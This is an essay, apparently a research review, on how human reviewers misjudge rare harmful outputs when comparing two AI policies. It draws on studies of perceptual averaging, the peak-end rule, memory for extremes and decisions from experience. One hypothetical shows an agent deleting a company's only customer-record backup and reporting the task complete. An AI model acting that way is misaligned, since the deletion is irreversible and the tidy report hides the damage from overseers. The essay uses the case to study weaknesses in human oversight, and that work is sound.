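Kanaya, Hayashi and Whitney (2018), in *Exaggerated groups*, found an error in the opposite direction. They showed people 1, 4, 8 or 14 flickering discs for three seconds, followed by a single disc, and asked which display had the larger average size or faster average flicker. People overestimated the averages of the groups, and the overestimate grew with the number of discs. In a second experiment, which always used four discs, the overestimate was largest when the discs differed most and absent when they were identical, so the number of discs alone can't explain it. The researchers conclude that large and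 fast-flickering discs attract attention and so count for more in the perceived average.

Wide variation strengthens both discounting and exaggeration, so it doesn't determine which will occur. Whether one end of the scale is more striking seems to matter more. A line tilted to the left attracts no more attention than one tilted to the right, but a big disc attracts more than a small one. The outliers in the discounting experiments also stood apart from a compact majority, whereas the discs in the exaggeration experiments covered the range more evenly. Sama and colleagues similarly interpret the literature as showing that people can leave outliers out of the average, but that striking items that still belong to the group pull the average towards themselves.

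Instructions also affect the perceived average. Nobody told the participants in the line experiments to expect outliers. In an experiment that Epstein and colleagues discuss, de Fockert and Marchant asked people to attend to the most extreme items in a display, and those items contributed more to the perceived average. A reviewer told to watch for harm may therefore weight it differently from one told only to judge which policy is better.

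People are most likely to discount odd items when a few differ sharply from a uniform majority, neither end of the scale is especially striking, and more ordinary items follow. They are most likely to exaggerate extreme items when the set is large and varied and its highest or lowest values attract attention. A reviewer might discount an obviously harmful output among ordinary ones because it stands apart from the majority, or exaggerate it because it is alarming. These experiments don't establish which influence would be stronger. If the harm is too subtle for the reviewer to notice, neither effect applies, because the reviewer will count the output as good.

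### How many items does the average include?

People seem to judge the average of a set from far fewer items than it contains. Whitney and Yamanashi Leib collected estimates from 21 studies of how many items contribute to the judgment. The number grows roughly with the square root of the set size N, and the best fit is N to the power 0.58. For a set of 50, this gives between 7 and 10 items. Kanaya and colleagues found that participants became more precise as the number of discs rose from one to four, but no more precise after that, which suggests that they effectively combined even fewer items, only two to four discs.

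These are effective numbers, so an estimate of seven means that people's judgments are about as precise as those of a perfect observer who averages seven randomly chosen items. People may use more items with less care, or may not choose them at random. Estimates also depend on the method, and researchers dispute them. Whitney and Yamanashi Leib used the lower figure wherever a study reported a range.

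With 50 ratings from each policy, an error-free reviewer finds A ahead of B on ordinary quality about 84% of the time. With only seven effective ratings from each, the standard error of the difference would rise from 0.3 to about 0.8, and the reviewer would find A ahead only about 65% of the time. If one of a policy's fifty outputs were harmful and the reviewer used only seven chosen at random, those seven would include the harmful one 14% of the time. Writing down a score for every output and calculating the average avoids both problems.

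### Comparing two sets of numbers

Once the outputs have scores, comparing two policies means comparing two lists of numbers. Statisticians do this with a t test. For two sets of n scores with the same standard deviation s, it calculates

t = (difference between the averages) / (s × √(2/n)).

A larger t is stronger evidence of a real difference. Doubling the difference between the averages doubles t, as does halving the spread or collecting four times as many scores.

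Obrecht, Chapman and Gelman (2007), in *Intuitive t tests*, found that people relied mainly on the difference between the averages and gave little weight to the sample size or the spread. A reviewer who did the same would be about as confident after 5 outputs per policy as after 50, given the same gap in average rating. With 5 outputs from each policy, A comes out ahead on ordinary quality only about 62% of the time.

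*Naïve statistics* (Trumpower and Fellus, 2008) gives a more favorable picture. Students with no training in statistics could perform a rough version of the analysis with some accuracy, and they partly understood that both the differences between groups and the variation within them matter. But both they and students who had studied statistics gave too much weight to the differences between groups. Together, the two studies suggest that people have some sense of spread but rely on it too little.

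Expertise doesn't prevent mistakes about sample size either. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1982) told people at two psychology meetings about an experiment with 20 subjects that had given a significant result (z = 2.23). They asked how likely a further group of 10 subjects was to give a significant result on its own in a one-tailed test. The median answer was about 85%. If the true effect is exactly as large as the first result suggests, the expected z for the smaller group is 2.23 × √(10/20), or 1.58. This is below the threshold of 1.645, so the chance of a significant result is only about 47%.

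The "law of small numbers" is an ironic name for the belief that even a small sample closely resembles the population it comes from. When harm is rare, this belief leads to false reassurance. A reviewer who holds it will take 50 clean outputs as a fair picture of the policy, although 95% of samples that size from policy A are clean.

### From circles to transcripts

Participants in the visual experiments looked at each set for between a twentieth of a second and about three seconds. A reviewer who spends a minute on each of fifty outputs takes most of an hour. According to Whitney and Yamanashi Leib, the number of items that people combine stops growing after a few hundred milliseconds, so the fast visual process can't combine fifty transcripts. If reviewers do discount outliers, they must do so through slower judgment and memory.

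Some of the experiments narrow this gap. The work on sequences shows that people can average items without seeing them all together, and the lifelikeness experiment shows that they can average a property that depends on meaning. The studies of numerical comparison go further, because participants made a considered judgment about two groups, as a reviewer must about two policies. But those participants were given a score for each item, whereas a reviewer has to work out how good each item is by reading it. Unusual items were also far more common in the line experiments, at two in twelve, than harm is under policy A, at one in a thousand.

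Reviewers can probably form a usable but imprecise impression of mean quality, and they will probably be too confident in comparisons based on small samples. These expectations rest on evidence from many kinds of material, including numbers. We can only guess whether reviewers will discount a harmful transcript or exaggerate it. Memory could also change the result, since the most extreme items may be the easiest to recall an hour later.

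A reviewer who discounted outliers only as much as participants did in the face experiment would still not choose A after seeing it do serious harm. Suppose 49 of A's outputs average 8.0 and one harmful output scores −10,000. The true average is about −192. If the harmful output gets about 45% of the weight of each other output, roughly the ratio Gibbs and colleagues found, the average is still about −84. To keep A ahead of B's 7.7, the reviewer would have to give the harmful output less than 0.15% of normal weight.

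The rating scale could distort the comparison more than the discounting does. On a scale from 1 to 10, the harmful output gets a 1, which lowers A's average only to 7.86. That is still above 7.7, so a reviewer who weighted every output equally would choose A.

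## When do the best and worst items dominate the judgment?

A reviewer who spends an hour reading fifty outputs has to judge the batch largely from memory. People remember some parts of a sequence better than others, and a few striking items can strongly influence the verdict.

### The worst moment and the last one

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial, with the other hand, began with the same 60 seconds and added 30 more while the water warmed by about one degree, which was less unpleasant but still unpleasant. Asked which trial they would repeat, 22 students (69%) chose the long one, even though it involved more pain in total. Most said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, although most also knew it had lasted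 longer.

The usual explanation is the peak-end rule. People judge an experience by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its final moment, and largely ignore how long it lasted. The two trials had equally bad worst moments, but the long one ended better. Eleven students felt little or no relief in the last 30 seconds, so the endings were about equal for them too. They split six to five in favor of the short trial.

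Kahneman and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that is closer to a reviewer's task. People read lists of discomfort ratings, supposedly made every five minutes by someone else, and judged how bad each episode was overall. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, even though its ratings add up to 19 rather than 15. Adding the 4 lowers the average rating only from 5 to 4.75, but it lowers the average of the peak and end ratings from 8 to 6. The cold-water choices are weaker evidence for the peak-end rule than they seem. They rule out the possibility that people added up the discomfort, but not that people averaged it, because the milder half minute lowers the average too.

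Later research has not settled whether the peak and end of an experience predict people's overall evaluations better than its average does. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and overall evaluations. The average did about as well, and duration had almost no effect. Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, point out that peaks, ends and averages tend to be highly correlated, so predicting well from two moments doesn't show that people ignored the rest. They showed 40 students a virtual-reality film with both pleasant and violent scenes, and found that average ratings predicted the remembered experience better than peak and end did. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children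 and Adults*, found no peak-end effect in three experiments with 988 people.

The peak-end rule seems to hold best for short, unpleasant experiences that vary in only one way. A batch of transcripts is long and varied, so its average quality will probably influence the verdict at least as much as its worst item. That helps, because the peak-end rule is an inefficient way to compare ordinary quality. With 50 outputs from each policy, A has a higher average than B about 84% of the time. A reviewer who averaged only the worst output and the last one would put A ahead about 60% of the time.

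Duration neglect may be the more serious problem. For a reviewer, the equivalent of duration is the number of outputs read. If reviewers neglect that too, one harmful output in 50 will leave much the same impression as one in 5,000, although the estimated rates differ by a factor of 100. But Liersch and McKenzie (2009) found in *Duration neglect by numbers* that the neglect disappeared when people saw the ratings as graphs.

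### Extreme outcomes in memory

The peak-end rule describes how people evaluate one experience. Other experiments have tested what people remember when they learn about several options by trying them, which is more like comparing policies. Madan, Ludvig and Spetch review 15 of these experiments, with more than 1,300 participants, in *Comparative inspiration*. They explain the results with an extreme-outcome rule, by which people remember the best and worst outcomes in a context better than the rest and give them more weight.

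In an experiment in *Living near the edge*, by Ludvig, Madan and colleagues, participants clicked on pictures of doors to win points. They chose between a safe door, which always gave the same number of points, and a risky door, which gave a higher or lower number with equal chances and had the same average. In the low-value pair, the safe door gave 25 points and the risky one 5 or 45. In the high-value pair, the safe door gave 75 and the risky one 55 or 95. By the second half of the experiment, people chose the risky door 53% of the time in the high-value pair but only 24% of the time in the low-value pair. Both risky doors paid 20 points more or less than the safe one, but the high-value door could produce the best outcome in the experiment and the low-value door the worst.

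In memory tests afterwards, people gave the first number that came to mind for each risky door. More gave 95 than 55, and more gave 5 than 45. They also misjudged how often the outcomes had occurred, thinking on average that 5 had come up 37 percentage points more often than 45, and 95 had come up 12 points more often than 55. Those who most exaggerated the frequency of the worst outcome tended to avoid its door, though the correlation was modest (−0.33). An earlier paper, *Remembering the best and worst of times* (Madan, Ludvig and Spetch, 2013), reports the same link between memory and choice.

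Even a small outcome can count as extreme. When Ludvig and colleagues repeated the experiment with losses only, −5 was the best outcome and −95 the worst, and people again took more risks in the pair that included the best. In a further experiment, outcomes one point away from the extremes had nearly the same influence as the extremes themselves, so an outcome doesn't have to stand apart from its neighbors to have this effect. The effect was weak in one group that saw a mix of gains and losses, where the difference in risk-taking was only 7 percentage points and barely significant. Researchers also disagree about the cause. *What is an extreme outcome in risky choice?*, by Holwerda and Newell, describes some accounts that give special influence only to the best and worst outcomes, and others in which influence grows steadily with distance from the middle.

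Reviewers don't win or lose points, but the bias toward extremes doesn't depend on doing so. In one experiment in *Biased confabulation in risky choice* by Mason, Madan and colleagues (2022), 117 people only watched. Each door stood for a neighborhood, and each number was the cash a resident kept at home. Afterwards, people recalled more numbers from the extreme ranges and misjudged the averages accordingly. Each risky door had the same true average as its matching safe door, but people put the low-value risky door's average about 55 points below its match and the high-value risky door's about 79 points above. Only 5% of the numbers they recalled had appeared, though 65% fell within the right ranges. They seem to have remembered roughly what each door was like, with the extremes too prominent, and filled in the specific numbers.

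*People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays* (Guo, Simonsen and colleagues, 2025) found the effect even in people who made their choices up to seven days after learning about the options.

The order of reading could therefore matter when someone compares two policies. Madan and colleagues consider it critical that their experiments mix the different pairs together, so that people judge every outcome against one common range. A reviewer who reads A's and B's outputs mixed together may remember the single worst output overall and mark down the policy that produced it, whereas one who reads the batches on separate days might remember the worst output from each policy and mark down both. None of this research used transcripts, and its extreme outcomes were common, each appearing half the time someone opened the door. Rare extreme outcomes may have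 a different effect.

### The case for remembering extremes

In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argue that giving extremes extra weight can be a good use of limited time, even though it seems like an error. They suppose that a person decides whether to do something by imagining a few possible outcomes and averaging their value, or utility, and they ask which outcomes the person should imagine.

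The obvious method, imagining outcomes as often as they would really occur, gives the right answer on average but works badly with few samples. For example, in Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, surviving might be worth 1 point for the thrill and dying minus a billion. Someone using this method would need to imagine 51 outcomes to be 99.99% sure of declining. If the chance of disaster were one in a million, they would need almost 700,000 samples to have even a 50% chance of imagining it at least once.

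A statistical technique called importance sampling avoids this. The person imagines outcomes from a different distribution, q, that favors the important ones, and then corrects for having done so. The error of the resulting estimate has two parts, its squared bias and its variance. As the number of samples s grows, the squared bias shrinks like 1/s² and the variance only like 1/s, so the best q is approximately the one that minimizes variance:

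q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o) − ū|.

Here p(o) is the probability of outcome o, u(o) is its utility, and ū is the expected utility of the action. The person is still trying to estimate ū, so Lieder and colleagues substitute the average utility of the outcomes of similar past decisions. In their method, called utility-weighted sampling, an outcome comes to mind more often the more probable it is and the further its utility lies from that average. To correct for the effect of distance, the person weights each imagined outcome by 1/|u(o) − ū| when averaging. With this method, the first outcome imagined in Russian roulette is death more than 99.99% of the time, so one sample is enough.

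To choose between two options by utility-weighted sampling, a person imagines pairs of outcomes, one for each option, and picks the option that wins more of the comparisons. The pairs that differ most come to mind most often. In an example from Lieder and colleagues, a person can take $1 for certain or a lottery ticket that wins $99 one time in ten and otherwise loses $1. The ticket is better, with an average gain of $9, but a person who imagined two outcomes at their true frequencies would miss the win 81% of the time. With utility-weighted sampling, imagining two outcomes leads to the right choice about 84% of the time.

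Utility-weighted sampling would also select B, the safer of policies A and B. In an ordinary comparison of one output from each, B wins only about 44% of the time. But two ordinary outputs differ by less than 2 points on average, while a harmful output from A scores about 10,000 points below an ordinary one from B. A plain count of wins ignores this difference in severity. If comparisons instead came to mind in proportion to their probability times the size of the difference, B would win about 91% of them.

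Lieder and colleagues tested one prediction of the theory by asking people how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015. The more extreme people considered an event, the more they tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events. They overestimated murder more than a hundredfold and underestimated moving house by about half. This fits the theory but doesn't show that memory is the cause, because newspapers also report murders and not house moves.

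The argument does not cover a reviewer who has never seen the disaster, because it assumes the disaster is already in mind and available to sample. In the memory-based version of the theory, each experience leaves a trace whose strength is proportional to |u(o) − ū|. If ū is the value of a typical output, someone who has read 1,000 of A's outputs and recognized one as seriously harmful would recall that output first about 89% of the time. Someone who has read 50 harmless outputs has no such trace. The theory also assumes that people judge values relative to the range they see, so in a batch without serious harm, the worst ordinary answer marks the bottom of the range.

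### How much should one bad act count?

In studies of how people judge each other and products, they often seem to average the good and bad items rather than add them up, so an extra item that is only mildly good can lower the overall impression. In experiments that Norman Anderson published in 1965, people liked someone described by two very favorable adjectives slightly better than someone described by the same two and two mildly favorable ones. Christopher Hsee found in 1998 that people offered less for a set of dishes with 31 intact pieces and 9 broken ones than others offered for a set with 24 intact pieces and none broken. People who saw both sets offered slightly more for the larger one.

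Averaging is the right rule for comparing policies, because a policy's expected value is an average and doesn't depend on how many outputs someone happened to read. But people don't weight all the items equally when they average. Immoral acts usually affect an impression more than moral ones do. The psychologists John Skowronski and Donal Carlston explain this by how much each act reveals about a person. Dishonest people behave honestly much of the time but honest people rarely steal, so a theft reveals more than an honest act. For ability, Skowronski and Carlston expect good performances to count more, since a weak chess player almost never plays a brilliant game but a strong one sometimes blunders.

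This reasoning applies well to policies. One seriously harmful output among 50 is strong evidence for A, and the harmless ones are almost no evidence either way, so a reviewer is right to let that output outweigh the other 49. A factual slip or a clumsy sentence is more like the chess blunder, and is much weaker evidence of what else the policy might do.

People may judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants saw forecasts by an algorithm, a person, both or neither, and then chose whose future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it over the person, even when they had just seen it do better. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the person after seeing the same mistake.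 This does not happen in every setting, and people sometimes prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. Where it does happen, it could distort a choice between an AI system and a human worker more than a choice between policies A and B, which are both machines. It could still hurt whichever policy happened to make a visible mistake in its sample.

### Salience is not severity

Salience is how strongly an item attracts attention and stays in memory, and severity is how much damage it does. They often go together, as when an assistant gives someone instructions for suicide. In that case, remembering extreme items best helps the reviewer reject the worse policy. When salience and severity don't match, the reviewer can give too much weight to a striking item that does little harm, or too little weight to a harmful item that is easy to overlook.

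The first mistake is to reject the safer policy over a vivid but minor blunder. Suppose one of B's fifty answers begins as tax advice and ends as a soup recipe. The user asks again and nobody is harmed, but the answer earns a rating of 1, which lowers B's average from 7.7 to about 7.57. A reviewer who judged each batch by its worst and last outputs would score B at about 4.4. A's worst answer in a typical harmless batch of 50 would rate about 4.6, which gives A a score of about 6.3. The gap between the policies grows from about 0.4 to about 2 points, so a near tie becomes a clear preference for A, even though A does a hundred times as much serious harm.

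The second mistake is to overlook serious harm because it looks routine. Suppose A is an agent freeing disk space on a company's server. It deletes a folder of old archives, which happens to hold the only backup of the customer records, and reports that the task is complete. The record is short and tidy, and a reviewer who doesn't know what was in the folder gives it an 8. The true average value of the batch is about −192, but the reviewer's average is still 8.0, and peak-end scoring wouldn't change the verdict either. Under utility-weighted sampling, a memory is stronger the further its value seems to be from the usual. This output seems to be worth exactly what A's outputs are usually worth, so it would leave no memory trace.

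Asking reviewers to pay more attention to extremes would correct neither mistake. They would give the soup recipe even more weight, and the deleted backup would still look like an ordinary output. Reviewers need to judge the consequences of an output, which may take knowledge that the transcript doesn't contain.

All of these effects also require the reviewer to have seen the extreme item and recognized it as extreme. Most reviewers who read 50 of A's outputs will see no serious harm, and the worst thing they remember will be a mediocre answer. If those who do see a serious harm recognize it half the time, only about one reviewer in 40 will remember one.

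## How much weight do people give to rare outcomes they learn about by sampling?

An extreme outcome can influence a reviewer only if it appears in the sample and the reviewer gives it weight when deciding. Psychologists study both steps with a task in which a participant tries two options with unknown outcomes, each as often as they like, and then chooses one for real. Researchers call these choices decisions from experience because participants learn the outcomes by sampling rather than from stated probabilities. The task is the closest laboratory model of a reviewer who reads outputs from policies A and B and then recommends one.

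### Two buttons

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students three problems each from a set of six. Each problem was a choice between two options. Half of the students read the outcomes and their probabilities on a screen. The other half saw only two buttons, and each click drew a random outcome from that button's option at no cost. These students could click the buttons in any order until they felt confident, then picked one to play for money, at 2 cents a point.

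In one problem, students chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an expected value of −3.2. Among students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled. When the choice was between a sure gain of 3 and a 10% chance of winning 32, the students who sampled gambled less often than those who read the odds (20% compared with 48%), so a greater taste for risk alone doesn't explain their choices. In both problems, they chose as if the rare outcome were less likely than it was.

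People who read the odds tend to make the opposite error. According to prospect theory, an influential account of how people choose between described risks, they give rare outcomes more weight than the probabilities justify. Researchers call this difference the description-experience gap.

Much of the gap in the loss problem came from what the students happened to see. Across the six problems, the median student clicked only 15 times, about seven times per button. Of the 25 students who sampled the loss problem, 12 saw the loss of 32 less often than its probability implied. All 12 took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

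### How large is the gap?

Wulff and colleagues combined 80 datasets covering more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. When people decided for themselves when to stop, they drew a median of 20 outcomes from the two options together. In 36% of trials, they missed at least one possible outcome, usually the rare one.

The analysis measures the gap in two ways. The rarest-outcome measure checks whether people who sampled chose as if they gave the single rarest outcome less weight than people who read the odds did. The prospect-theory measure counts how many choices match the theory's predictions, which are based on every outcome and give rare ones extra weight. If sampling makes people neglect rare outcomes, fewer of their choices should match.

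Overall, the gap was 9.7 percentage points on the rarest-outcome measure and 13.4 on the prospect-theory measure, both much smaller than the 36-point average in the original six problems. The size of the gap depended heavily on whether one option was safe, meaning it always gave the same outcome.

| Type of choice | Gap, rarest-outcome measure | Gap, prospect-theory measure |
|---|---|---|
| One safe and one risky option | 19.7 points | 20.1 points |
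| Two risky options | 2.1 points | 7.5 points |
| Two risky options, rarest outcome under 15% | 6.7 points | 12.4 points |

The smaller gap in the second row is not a reliable reason for reassurance about comparing AI policies, even though two policies are almost always both risky. Wulff and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks because both options may contain rare outcomes. If people neglect a rare loss in each, the two errors can cancel out. They also consider the prospect-theory measure more suitable for such choices, because the rarest-outcome measure ignores a second rare outcome even if it is nearly as rare. In 40% of the choices between two risky options, neglecting rare outcomes and overweighting them would have favored the same option, so no gap could have appeared. This was true of only 13% of the choices that included a safe option.

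The errors would not cancel for policies A and B. Serious harm takes an average of 10 points per output from A and only 0.1 from B, so a reviewer who neglects harm in both policies overrates A by a hundred times as much as B. B does harm so rarely that it behaves almost like a safe option in a sample of ordinary size. The errors would cancel completely only if both policies did harm equally often and equally badly, and then harm would be no reason to prefer either.

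In one of the original six problems, students chose between two risky options, a 2.5% chance of winning 32 and a 25% chance of winning 3. The first option has the higher expected value, 0.8 against 0.75. Among students who read the odds, 64% chose it, compared with only 12% of those who sampled, which ties for the widest gap of the six. About two thirds of the students who sampled had drawn only zeros from the first option.

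A small gap wouldn't prove that people chose well, either, because it's the difference between two groups of people, and both could be wrong. A reviewer choosing between policies needs to know whether sampling leads to the better one.

### What people miss because they stop early

According to Wulff and colleagues, sampling error is the largest cause of the gap, because small samples usually contain too few rare outcomes. Someone who draws ten times from each option has a 35% chance of never seeing an outcome with a probability of 10%. A reviewer who reads ten of A's outputs has a 99% chance of missing its serious harm, which occurs once in 1,000 outputs. To lower that chance to 35%, the reviewer would have to read about 1,050 outputs.

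People may stop early because small samples make choices look easy. In the trials that Wulff and colleagues analyzed, the two sample averages typically differed by about 40% of the larger one, while the expected values in the described problems typically differed by only 19%. Policies A and B truly differ in mean quality by 0.3 points, but with ten ordinary outputs from each, the sample averages would differ by about 0.6 points on average, and B would be ahead about a third of the time. A reviewer who stops when the difference looks clear will often stop because of chance.

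Circumstances affect how much people sample, but not by enough to help here. Wulff and colleagues list an experiment in which people drew 33 outcomes instead of 11 when payments were ten times as large, and still showed a gap of 13 points. People choosing for the long run, as a developer releasing a policy does, drew 34 outcomes, compared with 23 for people choosing for the short run. People competing with others stopped after one draw, whereas people without competitors took 18. People also sampled slightly more when losses were possible, and slightly less in the later problems of a session.

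People seem to usually choose the option their samples favor. They chose the option with the better sample average 66% of the time when they had seen every possible outcome, and 89% of the time when they had missed an outcome, perhaps because the choice looked easier. Reviewers whose samples happen to contain no serious harm may therefore be the most consistent in choosing whichever policy looks better on ordinary outputs.

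### Do the latest outcomes count more?

Recency, the tendency for later outcomes to influence a choice more than earlier ones, could make a small sample effectively smaller. If an overseer gives weight only to the last few outputs, a harmful one near the beginning of the batch will hardly affect the comparison. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into halves and predicted the choice from each half. Predictions from the first half were correct for 59% of choices, and those from the second half for 75%.

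Later studies disagreed about recency, and Wulff and colleagues found that the likely reason was who decided when to stop sampling. When participants decided, the later half of the sample predicted their choices better than the earlier half, by about 4 to 8 percentage points depending on the method. When the experimenter fixed the number of draws, the two halves predicted choices equally well. Fading memory can't easily explain this difference, because the fixed samples were longer on average and should have shown more recency.

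They suggest that the decision to stop creates the recency effect. Suppose a reviewer reads outputs from both policies until one looks clearly better. The reviewer will often stop just after a few unusually good or bad outputs. Those last outputs then agree with the final choice because they prompted the stop, even if the reviewer remembers the earlier ones equally well. Simulations of two such stopping rules produced recency similar to that in the experiments. Another possibility is that people who control the search update their opinion after every draw, while people with a fixed number of draws wait until the end. Under either explanation, recency should matter less for a reviewer who has to read a fixed batch.

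*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes a "wavy" pattern that earlier research found in people who make the same choice many times. After a rare event, their sensitivity to it falls for about three trials. It then rises to a peak some 12 to 15 trials after the event, as if they felt another was due, and fades again. If reviewers react this way, the effect of a harmful output on their verdict could depend on how many outputs they read after it.

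### What remains when the sample is fair

Sampling error is not the only cause of the gap, because the gap remains when people see each outcome about as often as its probability implies. Wulff and colleagues still found a gap when they looked only at the 3,681 trials in which the frequencies people saw were within 10% of the true probabilities. In two other experiments, people sampled without replacement, which let the experimenters match the frequencies exactly, and the gaps were 19 and 23 points.

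The gap between choices based on sampling and choices based on stated odds doesn't establish that people neglect rare outcomes they have seen. People tend to give rare outcomes too much weight when they are told the odds, so the gap would appear even if they weighted every sampled outcome exactly by its frequency. Attempts to estimate the weights directly have given mixed results, with 12 analyses finding that people underweight rare outcomes after sampling and 14 finding that they overweight them.

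Wulff and colleagues tentatively suggest that the weight depends on whether one of the options is safe. When one was, people seemed to weight the outcomes they had seen roughly by frequency. When both were risky, people seemed to overweight the rare ones, much as they do with stated odds. If this holds for policies, a reviewer who sees a harmful output might give it at least as much weight as its frequency warrants. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, accept that people choose somewhat differently when they learn the odds by sampling than when they are told them, but consider the causes and exact nature of this gap unclear.

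How well people learn the whole distribution of outcomes may also matter. *The Experience-Experience Gap* compares two learning tasks in which people chose between chests. In the task that made each chest's distribution easier to learn, people preferred chests that occasionally gave unusually high outcomes to chests that occasionally gave unusually low ones, as they usually do when they read the odds. In the other task, they had the opposite preference. A reviewer who knows how often each kind of output occurred may therefore choose differently from one who has only a general feeling about each policy. Wulff and colleagues cite limited evidence that people usually have a reasonable sense of the frequencies they have seen, but people may not use that sense when they choose.

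### When the rare outcome is also the worst

Research on sampling suggests that people may neglect the harm in policy A because it is rare, while research on memory suggests that they may exaggerate it because it is one of the most extreme outcomes. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023) tested the two influences together in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*. They recruited 250 students and excluded nine who too often chose plainly worse options.

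Participants clicked on pictures of doors to win or lose points, which they later exchanged for money. They made 288 choices between a safe door and a risky door, and after each one they saw what both doors gave. Every choice counted, whereas the students with the two buttons sampled first and then chose once. The two doors in each pair had the same expected value. The researchers analyzed the second half of the choices, when participants had had time to learn what each door did.

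For one group, the rare outcomes were also the most extreme. These participants chose between a sure gain of 4 and a 10% chance of winning 40, and in other trials between a sure loss of 4 and a 10% chance of losing 40. For the other group, the rare outcome was always zero, in the middle of the range. These participants chose between a sure gain of 36 and a 90% chance of winning 40, and in other trials between a sure loss of 36 and a 90% chance of losing 40.

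| Risky door | Rare outcome | Share of risky choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of −40, otherwise 0 | Worse and extreme | 79.1% |
| 90% chance of +40, otherwise 0 | Worse, not extreme | 91.3% |
| 10% chance of +40, otherwise 0 | Better and extreme | 24.4% |
| 90% chance of −40, otherwise 0 | Better, not extreme | 6.7% |

People usually took the risk when the rare outcome was the worse one and avoided it when the rare outcome was the better one, as if they mostly ignored it. They ignored it somewhat less when it was also extreme, with risky choices falling from 91% to 79% when the rare outcome was worse and rising from 7% to 24% when it was better. Rarity had a much larger effect than extremeness. Risky choices were more common when the rare outcome was the worse one than when it was the better one, by 67 percentage points among gains and 72 among losses.

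The smaller effect may instead arise because people who learn from experience are more willing to gamble for gains than for losses. The 79% comes from a choice between losses and the 91% from a choice between gains, and the other comparison also sets a gain against a loss, so this tendency alone would produce both differences. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (Ludvig and Spetch, 2011) found the same pattern with equally likely outcomes, so it doesn't require rare events. But the largest gain and largest loss in that study were also the extremes, so memory for extremes could explain its result as well. The earlier experiments on extremes that used only gains support the memory explanation, because people still took more risks in the high-value pair.

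Mason and colleagues explain their results with a model in which a person recalls three past outcomes from each door at random and chooses the door with the better average. If the risky door has a 10% chance of losing 40, all three memories are zeros with a probability of 0.9³, or 73%, and the door looks better than a sure loss of 4. A single memory of −40 lowers the average to −13.3, so the person chooses the safe door. The model therefore predicts 73% risky choices. It predicts the same for the gamble with a rare zero, where three memories of 40 beat a sure 36.

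To explain the difference between the groups, Mason and colleagues assumed that extreme outcomes were 5% more likely to enter the sample. If this means that −40 comes up 15% of the time instead of 10%, the prediction falls to 0.85³, or 61%. In the other group, 40 is the extreme outcome, so its probability rises from 90% to 95% and the prediction to 86%. People took more risks than this in both groups, but the model correctly predicts which group took more. Its best feature is that it doesn't assume people dislike or distort probabilities. People can neglect a rare loss they have seen many times simply because it isn't among the few cases they think of.

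The model predicts that a reviewer would usually fail to recall a rare harmful output. Suppose one of A's 50 outputs is seriously harmful and the reviewer recognizes it. Three memories chosen at random would include it only 6% of the time, and raising its chance of recall from 2% to 7% per memory would increase this to only 20%. The theory of utility-weighted sampling, in which a memory's strength depends on how far the outcome is from the usual, instead predicts that the reviewer would recall the harmful output first more than 99% of the time.

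The experiment gives some evidence against the second prediction. In the simplest form of utility-weighted sampling, each outcome comes to mind in proportion to its probability times the difference in payoff between the two options. The gamble is better than the sure loss by 4 points with a probability of 90%, and worse by 36 points with a probability of 10%. Both products are 3.6, so people should have split evenly, but 79% gambled. However, −40 was only ten times as bad as the sure loss, and people probably wouldn't remember it as well as they would remember an assistant encouraging a suicide. The experiment also used only one size of extreme loss, so it can't show how quickly memory improves as the harm gets worse.

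Relying on few memories also favors options that are usually better. In *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021), groups played a repeated game that modeled behavior in a pandemic, and people clearly preferred the dangerous option in the basic version. Two experiments with 312 participants supported the prediction that people become complacent when a risky choice usually turns out well. Policy A has a weaker version of this advantage, because it beats B in about 56% of comparisons, whereas the gamble with a rare loss of 40 beat the safe door 90% of the time. A reviewer who compared three ordinary outputs from each policy would choose A about 60% of the time.

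### From one in ten to one in a thousand

The rare outcomes in most of these experiments had probabilities near 10%, a hundred times the rate at which A does serious harm. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) addresses undesirable outputs so rare that ordinary sampling hardly reveals them. Mason's participants probably saw the loss of 40 more than a dozen times each. A reviewer would need to read more than 10,000 of A's outputs to see serious harm that often. The experiments are therefore more informative about a reviewer who has already seen a policy do harm several times than about the usual reviewer, who has seen none. Sampling error is enough to explain the usual reviewer's wrong choice.

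The stakes were also small. At 2 cents a point, the students with the two buttons stood to lose 64 cents. Neglecting the rare loss cost them less than half a cent on average, because the gamble was only 0.2 points worse than the sure loss. A, by contrast, is 9.6 points worse than B per output, so a well-informed reviewer would choose A only if they gave serious harm less than about 3% of the weight its true frequency deserves. People probably don't discount an outcome that much once they have seen it, but they may give it no weight if they haven't.

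Students who saw only zeros from a button had no reason to suspect that it could lose 32 points. People who review AI systems for safety usually know that serious harm is possible, so they may refuse to take a sample with no harmful behavior as evidence of safety. It is uncertain how much this knowledge helps. Wulff and colleagues suggest that long experience without an accident may help explain why warnings about rare risks often fail.

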